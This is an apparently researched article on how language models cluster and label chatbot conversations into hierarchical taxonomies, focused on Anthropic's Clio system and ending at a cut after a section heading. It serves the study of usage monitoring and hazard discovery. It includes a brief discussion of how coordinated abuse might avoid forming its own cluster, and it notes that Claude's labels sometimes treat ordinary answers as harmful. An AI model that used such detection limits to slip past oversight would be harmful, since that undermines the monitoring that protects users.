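# Hierarchical taxonomies built by language models from clustered conversations

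## From a mass of conversations to a tree of named groups

A taxonomy of conversations is a set of labelled categories, usually nested in levels, for sorting exchanges between people and an AI system. AI companies and researchers build such taxonomies with language models. Typically, a model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm or another model groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. The purposes include learning what people use chatbots for and finding hazards, meaning ways an AI system could cause or assist harm, that nobody had anticipated. The same methods work on red-team attacks, which are messages or conversations that someone writes to make a model behave harmfully.

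### Why reading and fixed lists fall short

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). At ten seconds per message, about 870,000 people would each have to read for eight hours to get through one day's messages. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and OpenAI now counts more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

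Reading a random sample of conversations works well for finding common uses but not rare ones. If a hazard appears in one message out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 1% chance of containing an example, although at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume there would be 25,000 examples a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), writing about *Clio*, Anthropic's system for analyzing conversations, give two more reasons against reading by hand: users share private information with chatbots, and some of the material distresses the people who review it.

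Automated tools categorized 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations without any researcher reading the messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Three topics, "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing", covered nearly 80% of the conversations. These categories show how people spend their time, but they are too broad to be of much use for finding hazards. Requests for a workout plan and for a dangerous diet would both count as practical guidance.

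A classifier (a program that assigns each text to one of a given set of categories) can count the harms on a list, but it cannot add new ones. When a text involves an unlisted harm, the classifier either labels it as the nearest listed harm or leaves it unflagged, and the totals look normal either way. Tests written before release have the same limit. Tamkin and colleagues write that such tests "can only test for issues we think to look for".

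Even lists that experts wrote carefully have gaps of this kind. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies, nine of them from deployed systems. Only 15 categories describe the user's own situation, and in 10 of those the AI system is the source of the harm. None covers ongoing harm that another person is doing to the user, so a child who tells a chatbot about being beaten at home fits no category. KORA, a framework that more than 30 child-safety experts developed, has a category with "Domestic Harm" in its name, but the category's definition covers what the model must not say.

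*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, similarly criticizes an earlier benchmark's 13 categories. Some overlap, such as economic harm and fraud, and none covers users' tendency to treat a model as a person. The list is also flat, which makes missing categories harder to notice. Revising lists helps only for a while because, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) points out, new capabilities and settings keep changing what people do with the models, often unpredictably.

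Lists are still the natural tool for tracking a harm that someone has already described. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that users reported, applied a list from the top down and also grouped the risk descriptions by similarity to catch themes the list lacked.

### From texts to points, and from points to groups

The similarity between conversations is usually measured with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A neural network produces the numbers after training on examples of sentences that do and do not mean roughly the same thing. If an embedding had only two numbers, each text would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the distance between two points would be the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Real embeddings contain hundreds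 of numbers, but the same formula works.

K-means then divides the points into k groups, where someone chooses k. It starts from k provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average position of its assigned points. It repeats these last two steps until no point changes group.

In six invented conversations, users ask for a soup recipe (A), a bread recipe (B), a dinner menu (C) and help with code (D, E and F). In this example, k is 2 and the centers start at A and C, which is a poor choice because both are about food.

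| Conversation | Position | Round 1: distance to (0, 0) | Round 1: distance to (3, 1) | Group | Round 2: distance to (0, 1) | Round 2: distance to (6, 4) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 1 |
| D | (6, 5) | 7.8 | 5 | 2 | 7.2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | (7, 4) | 8.1 | 5 | 2 | 7.6 | 1 | 2 |
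| F | (8, 6) | 10 | 7.1 | 2 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2 |

In round 1, the dinner menu conversation is grouped with the programming conversations. The average of A and B is (0, 1), and the average of C, D, E and F is (6, 4), so those become the new centers. In round 2, C is closer to the first center and changes group. The centers move to (1, 1) and (7, 5), and a third round would change nothing. K-means is designed to reduce the sum of squared distances from each point to its own center. This sum fell from 30 after the first round to 12 after the second. The algorithm can get stuck in an arrangement that is not the best, so people often run it several times from different starting centers.

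A seventh conversation, G, in which someone describes being hit by a partner, lies far from the others at (1, 9). It is 8 units from the food center and 7.2 from the programming center. K-means must assign every conversation to a group, so G joins the programming group and moves its center to (5.5, 6). With k set to 3, G might get its own group, depending on where the centers start.

### Word lists, labels and levels

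K-means returns numbered groups, and someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common. The same problem arose before chatbots with topic models, which have been popular since the early 2000s. These models treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. The algorithm infers both from which words occur together. The reader sees the most probable words for each topic, such as "play, film, movie, theater", and has to guess the theme.

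Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested how well people could do this. They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They showed paid participants a topic's five most probable words plus one word from elsewhere, and asked which word did not belong. The intruder is easy to spot if the topic makes sense. One topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its words, and 87.5% of participants picked "taxis", although it was one of the topic's own words. The kind of model that was generally best at predicting unseen text did worst on this test. Finer-grained topics also tended to be harder to interpret. Still, Chang and colleagues concluded that topics were useful for exploring a collection, and many of the word lists made sense.

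Embeddings have since improved the grouping. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) compared methods by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match human-made categories and about 0 when the match is no better than chance. On 3,080 banking questions in 77 categories, the best-known topic model scored 0.20. K-means scored 0.55 with embeddings from an older, smaller network and 0.62 with embeddings from a large language model. On Reddit comments sorted by emotion, all three scored 0.04 or less. Texts that are close in an embedding tend to share a subject, but one writer can be angry about it and another grateful.

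Better groups still need labels, each consisting of a name and a short description. A label lets a person judge a group without reading its contents, and lets a model decide whether a new text belongs there. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that a varied group may get an overly broad label that hides an important part of it.

Levels make a large number of labels manageable. Suppose an analysis yields 3,000 base clusters, the groups made directly from conversations. That is too many labels to read attentively. Grouping them under 300 parent categories, and those under 30 broader ones, lets a reader reach any base cluster by looking through 30 labels, then about 10, then about 10 more. But a reader who sees nothing worrying in a top-level label will probably never open it, and could easily miss a base cluster about domestic violence if it is under "Relationship advice" instead of "Personal safety".

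### The choices behind every system

Two systems can start from the same conversations and produce very different trees. Most of the difference comes from six decisions.

- What to extract from each text. A system can work from the whole conversation, a summary, or a facet, which is a single attribute such as the request made or the language used. Whatever the extraction omits cannot affect the grouping. If the facet is the task, a user who mentions a violent partner while asking for help with a letter to a landlord has simply asked for help with a letter.

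- What decides similarity. Distance between embeddings is one answer. Another is a language model's judgement under a goal instruction, a plain-language statement of what the grouping should be based on, as in the method GoalEx. There is often more than one right answer: two of Löwe and Silcock's benchmarks contain the same 2,974 requests to a digital assistant, sorted by intent into 60 categories in one and by domain into 18 in the other.

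- How many groups to make. With too few, a rare hazard disappears into a larger group, and with too many it breaks into fragments that look like noise. *Towards Trustworthy AI* used the elbow method, which means trying several values of k and stopping where further groups bring little improvement, though the stopping point is often a matter of taste. Language models don't settle the question either. When Löwe and Silcock ran two earlier methods on the 77 categories of banking questions, without giving them sample categories, one produced 5 groups and the other 131.

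- Whether every text needs a place. Coverage is the share of texts that fall into some named category. K-means normally reaches 100% automatically, as it did with conversation G, so for k-means the figure means very little. Microsoft's TnT-LLM has an "Other" category for texts that fit nowhere, and Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, count a smaller "Other" as better coverage. For hazard finding, though, those uncovered texts may be the most interesting ones in the collection.

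- Who names the groups, and when. The namer can be a person or a labelling model, the language model that writes the labels or assigns texts to them. If naming comes after grouping, the label depends on which members the model happened to read. If it comes first, a hazard that was absent from the texts the model read is unlikely to get a category.

- How to nest them. A system can build upward, collecting base clusters under parent categories, or downward, dividing broad categories into narrower ones. Building downward carries a particular risk: a text that goes into the wrong broad category at the start has no route to the right narrow one.

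### What counts as finding a hazard

Adjusted Rand scores measure how well a method recovers categories that people had already written down. When the goal is to find unlisted hazards, success can reasonably be defined as producing a group that meets three conditions. The group must be new, meaning that no category on the existing list covers it. Its label must be correct and specific enough to convey the harm. The group must also be visible to someone who is allowed to examine the underlying conversations, or at least enough detail about them to check whether the label is true.

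A system can fail on any one of these while doing well on the others. If it correctly groups 400 conversations with children who are being hurt at home but labels them "Family communication", the hazard is still hidden. The hazard also stays hidden if the label is right but a privacy filter removes the group before any analyst sees it. An alarming label that no one can check is only a lead, because the model that wrote it may have misread a few role-playing games.

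Whether a group is new depends on the list it is compared with. Domestic violence is a familiar topic to social workers, but by the audit's count it would be new relative to all 17 of the taxonomies examined. The definition also doesn't take size into account. A group of 30 conversations can matter more than one of 30,000, but k-means is much better at finding the larger group because it places its centers according to where most of the points are.

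## How Anthropic's Clio builds its tree

Anthropic published Clio's design and prompts in December 2024, so outsiders can follow the system from start to finish. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations", after the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic has called the system Anthropic Insights since August 2026. A small language model summarizes each conversation, and k-means groups the summaries. A larger model then labels the groups and arranges the labels in levels. The published version used Claude 3 Haiku as the small model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the larger one, both from 2024.

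### From a conversation to two sentences

A run starts with a random sample of conversations, and the sampling method affects the results. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled whole conversations, so each had the same chance of selection. For others, they sampled Claude's replies and then kept one transcript per conversation, which favors long conversations. If they sampled one reply in 1,000, a conversation with one reply would have a 0.1% chance of being included, and one with 40 replies about 4%. Sampling replies is probably better for catching harms that build up over many turns, though it makes those harms look more common than they are.

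Analysts can also filter the sample first. Claude 3 Haiku reads each conversation and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it relates to US politics or voting, and Clio keeps only the conversations that get a yes. Rare kinds of requests then make up a larger share of the sample and are more likely to form their own clusters. But to write the question, analysts must already suspect roughly what kind of problem they are looking for.

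Clio next extracts each conversation's facets. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For the others, Claude 3 Haiku reads the conversation and answers a question. For the request facet, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Other questions cover the task, the human languages used, and how concerning the conversation is for safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clio clusters only the open-ended answers. Analysts can then sort or color the clusters by language or rating, for example to look first at the request clusters with the highest concern ratings.

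For open-ended questions, Tamkin and colleagues instruct the model to answer in at most two sentences, and in English whatever language the user wrote in. The common language helps the later grouping, because the same request in Georgian and in Spanish should produce similar summaries. They also tell the model to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to be specific about harmful content. One sample answer in their prompt describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and got a refusal.

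Clio's designers also write the start of each answer. For the request facet, it is "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completes the sentence. This keeps the summaries uniform, but it is awkward when the user mostly discloses something. If a child describes being beaten at home and asks for nothing in particular, the model still has to finish a sentence about a request. It might write "provide support with a difficult family situation", and Clio would have only that sentence to work with in later steps.

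### How the question decides what is similar

Clio groups conversations by comparing the answers to one facet question about each conversation, rather than the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of asking about the overall topic or about the user's prompting style. The same collection would be grouped differently depending on which question was asked.

Three invented conversations show what this means for hazards.

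| Conversation | Answer to "What is the task?" | Answer to "What danger to the user, if any, comes up?" |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant wants a letter asking for new locks, because a former partner who hit her still has a key | Write a letter to a landlord | Violence from a former partner |
| A tenant wants a letter asking for a quieter boiler | Write a letter to a landlord | None |
| A user wants a poem about being afraid of a partner | Write a poem | Fear of a partner |

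Clio would group the two letters together, apart from the poem, if the analyst asked about the task, but would group the letter about locks with the poem if the analyst asked about danger. An analyst who asks only about tasks could run Clio on millions of conversations and never see a cluster about violent partners.

Always asking about dangers would create a problem, because a model tends to find whatever the question presupposes. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns about questions that require a judgement on every conversation. Its example is a question about the user's attitude to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, the model might conclude that they dislike running, because reading is sedentary. Likewise, if asked what Claude did wrong, the model will name a fault even where there was none, and the clusters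 will make faults look common and serious. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations. The invented danger question includes the words "if any" for this reason.

Small errors in the wording of a facet question are hard to catch. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, write their own facet questions and receive the resulting clusters. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare answers with transcripts. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude conversations, and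 Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which the researchers could not read.

### Grouping and labelling the summaries

A freely available network called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. K-means then divides the embeddings into base clusters. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked "surprisingly well", although they don't name the alternatives or give scores for them. They also note that conversation types mostly shade into one another instead of forming separate clumps. Requests for help with a cover letter run gradually into requests for career advice, and those into complaints about a boss. K-means divides this continuum into clusters, so the exact position of a border is often arbitrary.

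Splitting a large topic across clusters does little damage, since a reader who finds several clusters about cover letters will understand that they go together, but a small topic can disappear. Suppose 40 conversations involve the same unlisted harm, and the cluster borders divide them evenly among four clusters of 100 conversations each. The harm then makes up a tenth of each cluster and probably appears in none of their names. According to Anthropic, variation in how Claude describes a behavior can also split one topic over several clusters, and a single cluster can contain several distinct small topics.

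The number of clusters, k, determines how small a topic can be and still be likely to get its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset, sometimes to many thousands, but don't publish the exact values. They explain that knowing k would help someone work out how much coordinated abuse could go on without showing up as a distinct cluster. If k-means divides 100,000 conversations into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 100 members. A spammer's 15 conversations would probably end up inside a larger group, while 500 nearly identical ones would probably fill at least one cluster. This is only a rough guide, because a smaller group can get its own cluster if its conversations are very similar to each other and very different from the rest.

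The secrecy makes sense for catching spammers, but it also prevents anyone outside Anthropic from estimating how small a hazard Clio is likely to separate from the conversations around it. Anthropic takes the opposite approach when it reviews the privacy of the research data it releases, and assumes that an attacker knows everything about how the method works.

To label a base cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster. It also reads the 50 summaries closest to the cluster's center among those that k-means assigned to other clusters. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the summaries inside the cluster and distinguish them from the ones outside. Without the outside summaries, a model that reads 50 requests for deceptive emails might call them "Write persuasive emails". Reading 50 ordinary marketing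 requests as well gives it a reason to mention the deception. Tamkin and colleagues ask for this precision directly, and give "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good name.

The prompt also includes an instruction to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. This is a sensible rule for naming clusters, but it makes rare hazards easy to miss. If 5 conversations in a cluster of 100 involve a new harm, a random sample of 50 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The sample will typically include two or three, and following the instruction means leaving the harm out of the name. In a cluster of 1,000, there is a 77% chance that the sample includes none of the five. So a hazard generally has to make up most of a base cluster before it can appear in the name.

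### Nesting the labels

A run can produce thousands of base clusters. Clio builds the tree upward from their labels, without going back to the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it builds each new level.

1. Embed the labels. The network that embedded the summaries now turns each cluster's name and description into 768 numbers.
2. Form neighborhoods. K-means groups these embeddings, with k chosen so that a neighborhood contains 40 clusters on average. The full list of labels might be too long for Claude to read in one go.
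3. Propose parents. For each neighborhood, Claude reads the labels inside it and those of the nearest clusters outside it, then suggests broader names. Reading a little past the border reduces the risk of overcounting or undercounting a theme that lies across it.
4. Remove duplicates. Claude merges similar suggestions from all the neighborhoods into a single list of distinct names.
5. Assign the children. Claude places each cluster under the one parent that fits best. The program shuffles the list of parents each time, since a model might otherwise favor names near the top.
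6. Rename the parents. Claude writes a new name and description for each parent category, based on the clusters that actually ended up in it.

The parents then become the clusters for the next round, and the process repeats until the top level is small enough to read comfortably.

The size of each level follows from a ratio. If n_base is the number of base clusters, n_top the number of top categories and L the number of levels including the base, then each level should have this many times as many categories as the level below it:

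n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and 3 levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 categories. With 4 levels, the ratio would be (10/1,000)^(1/3), or about 0.215, and the levels would have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each step up the tree, so a reader chooses among a similar number of options each time.

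For the three-level tree, the two rounds of nesting would look roughly like this, if the neighborhoods share the target number of names evenly.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters to place | 1,000 | 100 |
| Target number of parents | 100 | 10 |
| Neighborhoods | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| Names proposed per neighborhood | about 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Acceptable number of parents | 50 to 150 | 5 to 15 |

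The last row comes from the prompts, which allow between half and one and a half times the target number of categories. Tamkin and colleagues give the range as n_l ± 1.5 n_l in their description of the algorithm, but this must be a mistake because it would allow a negative number of categories.

Claude, rather than k-means, makes most of the decisions in this procedure. The k-means neighborhoods only determine which labels Claude reads together when it proposes names. In the assignment step, Claude can place a cluster under a parent that came from a different neighborhood. For example, a cluster about fake charity appeals might start among clusters on fundraising and end up under a fraud category that Claude proposed while reading about bank scams. A method that nested clusters purely by distance could not easily make that correction.

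Tamkin and colleagues also tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated points ungrouped. Agglomerative clustering starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They found the results "inferior to the Claude-based approach", but they give no figures, examples or description of the comparison. Perhaps the trees were harder to read, which would be a good reason to reject these methods for browsing. It would be weak evidence against using them to find hazards, since a method that sets the oddest clusters aside might be useful there.

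### What happens to a hazard on the way up

Suppose a base cluster is correctly labelled as being about violence from a partner, and the 39 others in its neighborhood are about dating, divorce and family arguments. Claude has to propose about four parent names for these 40 clusters, so each name has to cover about ten on average. The prompt allows a parent that covers a single cluster, but a harm that occupies only one base cluster will often have to share a parent with ordinary topics.

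Tamkin and colleagues, however, tell Claude in their prompts that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", both when it proposes parents and when it removes duplicates. They also ask for specific names over vague ones. Claude therefore has some reason to make partner violence the subject of one of its four names, or to keep that name when it merges similar suggestions.

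This preference is missing from the last two steps. When Claude assigns clusters, it must choose one parent for each. It can't place a cluster under both "Relationship advice" and "Personal safety", and there is no "Other" category for clusters that don't fit well anywhere. When Claude renames a parent, the new name must reflect all of the clusters inside, whereas a base cluster's name only has to reflect most of its contents. If one cluster about partner violence sits with nine about dating, an accurate name for all ten is likely to be something like "Give advice on romantic relationships". Claude is still instructed to describe harmful topics specifically, but a name that mentioned partner violence would not be true of the other nine clusters.

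WildChat examples that Tamkin and colleagues published show how much detail can disappear by the top level, even with harmless material.

| Conversation | Base cluster | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing graphics-card use while training a language model | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
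| Listing things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
| Why a team in a Roblox game wants to play ranked matches | Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings | Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies | Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment |

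The base labels are good, and the middle ones are mostly fine, apart from one that groups a sports business with Roblox players. At the top, a question about graphics cards and a question about metaphysics share a category whose name would suit almost any conversation with a chatbot, so it wouldn't help a reader looking for a hazard decide whether to open the category. In another example, about a character for the game Minecraft, the base cluster and the top category have the same name.

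A top-level label is four steps away from what users typed. Claude summarizes each conversation, labels groups of summaries, names groups of labels, and then names groups of those names. Each step keeps what is common and drops the unusual material that analysts searching for hazards need. Analysts can bypass the tree by sorting the base clusters by concern rating and starting with the worst. This works when the model recognizes individual conversations as concerning, but it won't help much when each conversation looks innocent on its own.

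Anthropic now describes the wording about harm as favoring recall over precision, which means Clio catches more of the real harms but also describes more harmless conversations as harmful. Claude's own habits add to the effect. In the company's examples, legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats becomes "overconfidence". Favoring recall is reasonable for someone looking for unlisted hazards, as long as they can open the conversations and check. Someone who sees only the labels could easily overestimate how much is going wrong, and Anthropic advises against using the labels to measure how common a harm is.

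### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. They assumed 1,000 base clusters and 1,000 tokens per conversation. A token is a word or piece of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.

| Step | Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
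| Labels | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Nesting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |

The summaries account for over 90% of the total because they are the only step in which a model reads the conversations.

The figures for the other two steps look too low. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens of reading for each label, but labelling a cluster requires reading 100 summaries, which are 100 tokens each in the same estimate. At 10,000 tokens per cluster, labelling would cost about $31. The estimate for nesting is 18 tokens per base cluster, barely enough for its name. In the assignment step alone, Claude reads several hundred words of instructions and a list of around 100 parents for every base cluster. At 2,000 tokens per cluster, that would add about $6. Even with these corrections, the whole run would probably cost less than $100.

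The low price helps analysts find hazards because no single run shows everything. They can reuse the summaries to try a different k, paying only for new labels and a new tree. A separate pass with a new facet question costs roughly another $45. An analyst could ask about tasks, dangers to the user, and dangers to other people in separate passes, then compare the three trees for a few hundred dollars.

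Repeating a run is also informative because, according to Anthropic, two runs on the same data produce different clusters. K-means depends on its starting centers, and Tamkin and colleagues ran the labelling and nesting models at a temperature of 1, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the choice of words. A hazard that appears in one run and not the next may well be real but close to the limit of what k-means can separate, so its absence from a single run is weak evidence that it is missing from the data.

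### Copies by other people

Because Clio's prompts are public, other programmers have rebuilt the system. *Kura*, by jxnl, is an open-source library that summarizes conversations, groups them with a faster variant of k-means and then builds a hierarchy of clusters. Its example run processes 190 programming conversations in about 22 seconds. Users can swap the model at any stage without changing the rest of the system.

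In *Show HN*, Phylliida (2025) announced a version of Clio for language models that run on a user's own computer. No outside company has to process the texts, which could matter to an organization with sensitive conversations. Phylliida ran it on about 400,000 WildChat conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and put the tree online. Because WildChat is public, readers can go from a category down to an individual conversation and judge whether the label is right, which they can't do with Anthropic's published clusters.

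In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a third, local reconstruction of Clio to test whether an attacker could extract private information from it. They chose Clio partly because other companies had not published enough detail about their systems, such as the prompts. They left out the nesting stage, which builds the tree, arguing that it mainly improves the user interface and that users can see the base clusters anyway.

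Nesting cannot create a base cluster or repair a bad one. If k-means has split conversations about one hazard across four groups, no arrangement of parents will bring them together. But few analysts would get through thousands of unsorted labels, so the tree still affects which hazards they find.

### How Anthropic's own use has changed

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) made the first big change to what went into the tree. The paper examined which kinds of work people were using Claude for. It used Clio's method to build a hierarchy from the nearly 20,000 task statements in O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. Claude then placed each of a million conversations by starting at the top of the hierarchy and choosing a branch at each level until it reached a task.

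Walking down a tree avoids comparing each conversation with all 20,000 statements. If the tree had three levels and branched evenly, Claude would choose among about 27 options three times, since 27 × 27 × 27 is 19,683. Although this analysis used Clio, its categories come from job descriptions instead of what people typed, so it loses the feature that makes Clio interesting for hazards. Handa and colleagues mention that someone asking for personal diet advice may end up under a dietitian's task, and that a fixed list of occupations cannot account for entirely new kinds of work. A harm that corresponds to no job would be equally hard to see. Handa and colleagues also counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

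The 2026 pilot with outside researchers went back to building clusters from conversations. Each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic says the prompts were substantially the same as in 2024, so the wording about harm remained, as did its side effects.

The company also describes how it handles clusters that are too small to release: it drops some and merges others. Merging keeps more conversations in the results, but some of the released clusters then combine unrelated activities, and a label has to cover all of them. For privacy reasons Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies, which will make small hazards harder to find in the released data. Its safety staff don't face the same limit. They use a different version of the system, whose results they can link to individual accounts, according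 to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

All these versions are limited to one cluster per conversation for each open-ended facet, yet Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then mentions wanting to hurt a colleague, the conversation still gets one summary and one place in the tree.

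Anthropic now recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. Fixed categories help count rare cases, such as those in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which used the system on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. If those percentages refer to the whole sample, the violations amount to about five conversations. K-means would have little chance of giving those five their own cluster, so the company could probably count them only because it already had a rule describing what to look for.

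## What Clio's tests show and what it found about misuse

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in two ways. Reviewers compared the output of each step with real conversations, and the team ran Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they had chosen in advance. Clio did well on both tests, but neither measured whether it can find a rare harm that nobody has listed.

### Checking each step by hand

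Reviewers checked Claude's summaries against 200 conversations. Half came from a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, and in the other half, Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged the last turn as potentially harmful. Reviewers also checked the titles of clusters and parent categories built from both kinds of conversation.

| What the reviewers checked | Number | Accurate overall | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
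|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of base clusters | 183 | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of parent categories | 183 | 97% | 95% | 99% |

The main problem with the summaries was that Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics, though it typically kept the more harmful ones. This is useful for safety work, but it depends on the model correctly identifying which requests are harmful, which is probably harder for unlisted harms. The better result for flagged conversations could easily be due to chance, since it was a difference of five between two samples of 100.

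The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to base clusters, about 32 per cluster. On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations, or roughly one per cluster, did not clearly belong. In a typical error, a request to analyze a stock was placed under "analyze business case studies". This is a very good result for describing how people use Claude. But a conversation about a new harm may fit badly wherever k-means puts it, so a few of the misplaced conversations could be the ones that people searching for hazards need to find.

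When the title of a cluster of flagged conversations was wrong, the most common fault was being too generic about the type of harm. But 96% of the 83 titles were accurate, which leaves only about three bad ones, too few to show how often this happens. These clusters were also easy to title because every conversation in them had already triggered a safety tool, so the titles didn't have to cover harm alongside ordinary topics.

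For the parent categories, the reviewers checked 1,094 assignments, about six clusters per parent, and found that 97% of the titles accurately reflected their contents. Accuracy is easy to achieve at this level, since titles as vague as those at the top of the WildChat tree would pass. The reviewers did not check whether a reader could guess from a title that the category contained a particular harm.

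They also rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was and compared their ratings with Claude's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.84. So Claude's ratings are a reasonable way to choose which conversations to read first. The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless and the ratings vary less.

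### A test with known answers

An error in one step can cause an error in a later one. If a summary leaves out a harm, the conversation may go into a cluster whose title fits the summary, and a reviewer who compares titles with summaries will see nothing wrong. A test of the whole system can catch such errors if the testers know the right answers in advance.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 ordinary categories, such as financial planning, and 18 concerning ones, such as making illegal drugs. A "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, divided each category into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening messages for each topic, with random variations in length, tone and language, and continued the conversations as if it were replying to real users. This produced 19,476 ordinary and 19,488 concerning conversations in 15 languages.

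Clio summarized these conversations and formed base clusters as usual. The team then gave it the true top-level categories and had it place each base cluster under the best match. In the ordinary set, 94% of conversations ended up in the right category, and in the concerning set 84% did. Random guessing would have scored about 5%. About 1,200 ordinary conversations and 3,100 concerning ones were put in the wrong category.

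The team suggests that evasive output from Claude explains part of the lower score. Overlapping categories may explain another part. A conversation about a supposed plot to suppress a miracle cure would fit both "Questions about fringe conspiracy theories" and "Discussions promoting pseudoscientific health practices", but the test would count only one as correct.

Because Clio received the true categories, these scores measure only whether it can assign conversations to existing categories. The test skipped the steps in which Claude proposes parent names, merges duplicates and renames the results. Finding unlisted hazards depends on those steps, because nobody can name the categories in advance. A more relevant test would have left one category, such as drug manufacturing, off the list and checked whether Clio created it.

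The categories were also large, averaging about 1,000 conversations each, so k-means had many examples of every topic. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Clio would detect a harm that appears in 20 conversations out of 20,000.

Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% for English to 92.7% for Georgian. This is encouraging because English-speaking staff would miss some harms in other languages. However, the breakdown covers only the ordinary conversations, and a summarizing model might handle a recipe request in Georgian better than a veiled threat.

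The team also ran Clio on both sets without giving it any categories, which is much closer to how analysts would use it to look for hazards. They judged the results by where the conversations from each true category ended up. Most of the software questions went to a category about software development, and the largest group of conversations about cheating at school went to "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But many questions about geopolitics went to "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where no one would think to look for them.

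Tamkin and colleagues call the results sensible, and the published examples mostly support that. But they report no overall score for this run, such as the adjusted Rand index, although they had the true categories and could have calculated one. Without a score, it is hard to compare Clio's invented categories with another system's, or to tell whether a newer model does better.

Handa and colleagues later matched individual Claude conversations to occupational tasks, then repeated the analysis by matching whole Clio clusters instead. The results were similar for many questions, such as how much use came from each group of occupations. So clusters can be used in place of conversations to measure large shares of use. But a hazard that makes up a tiny share could disappear from the clusters without noticeably changing any of those figures.

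### Different rules for safety work

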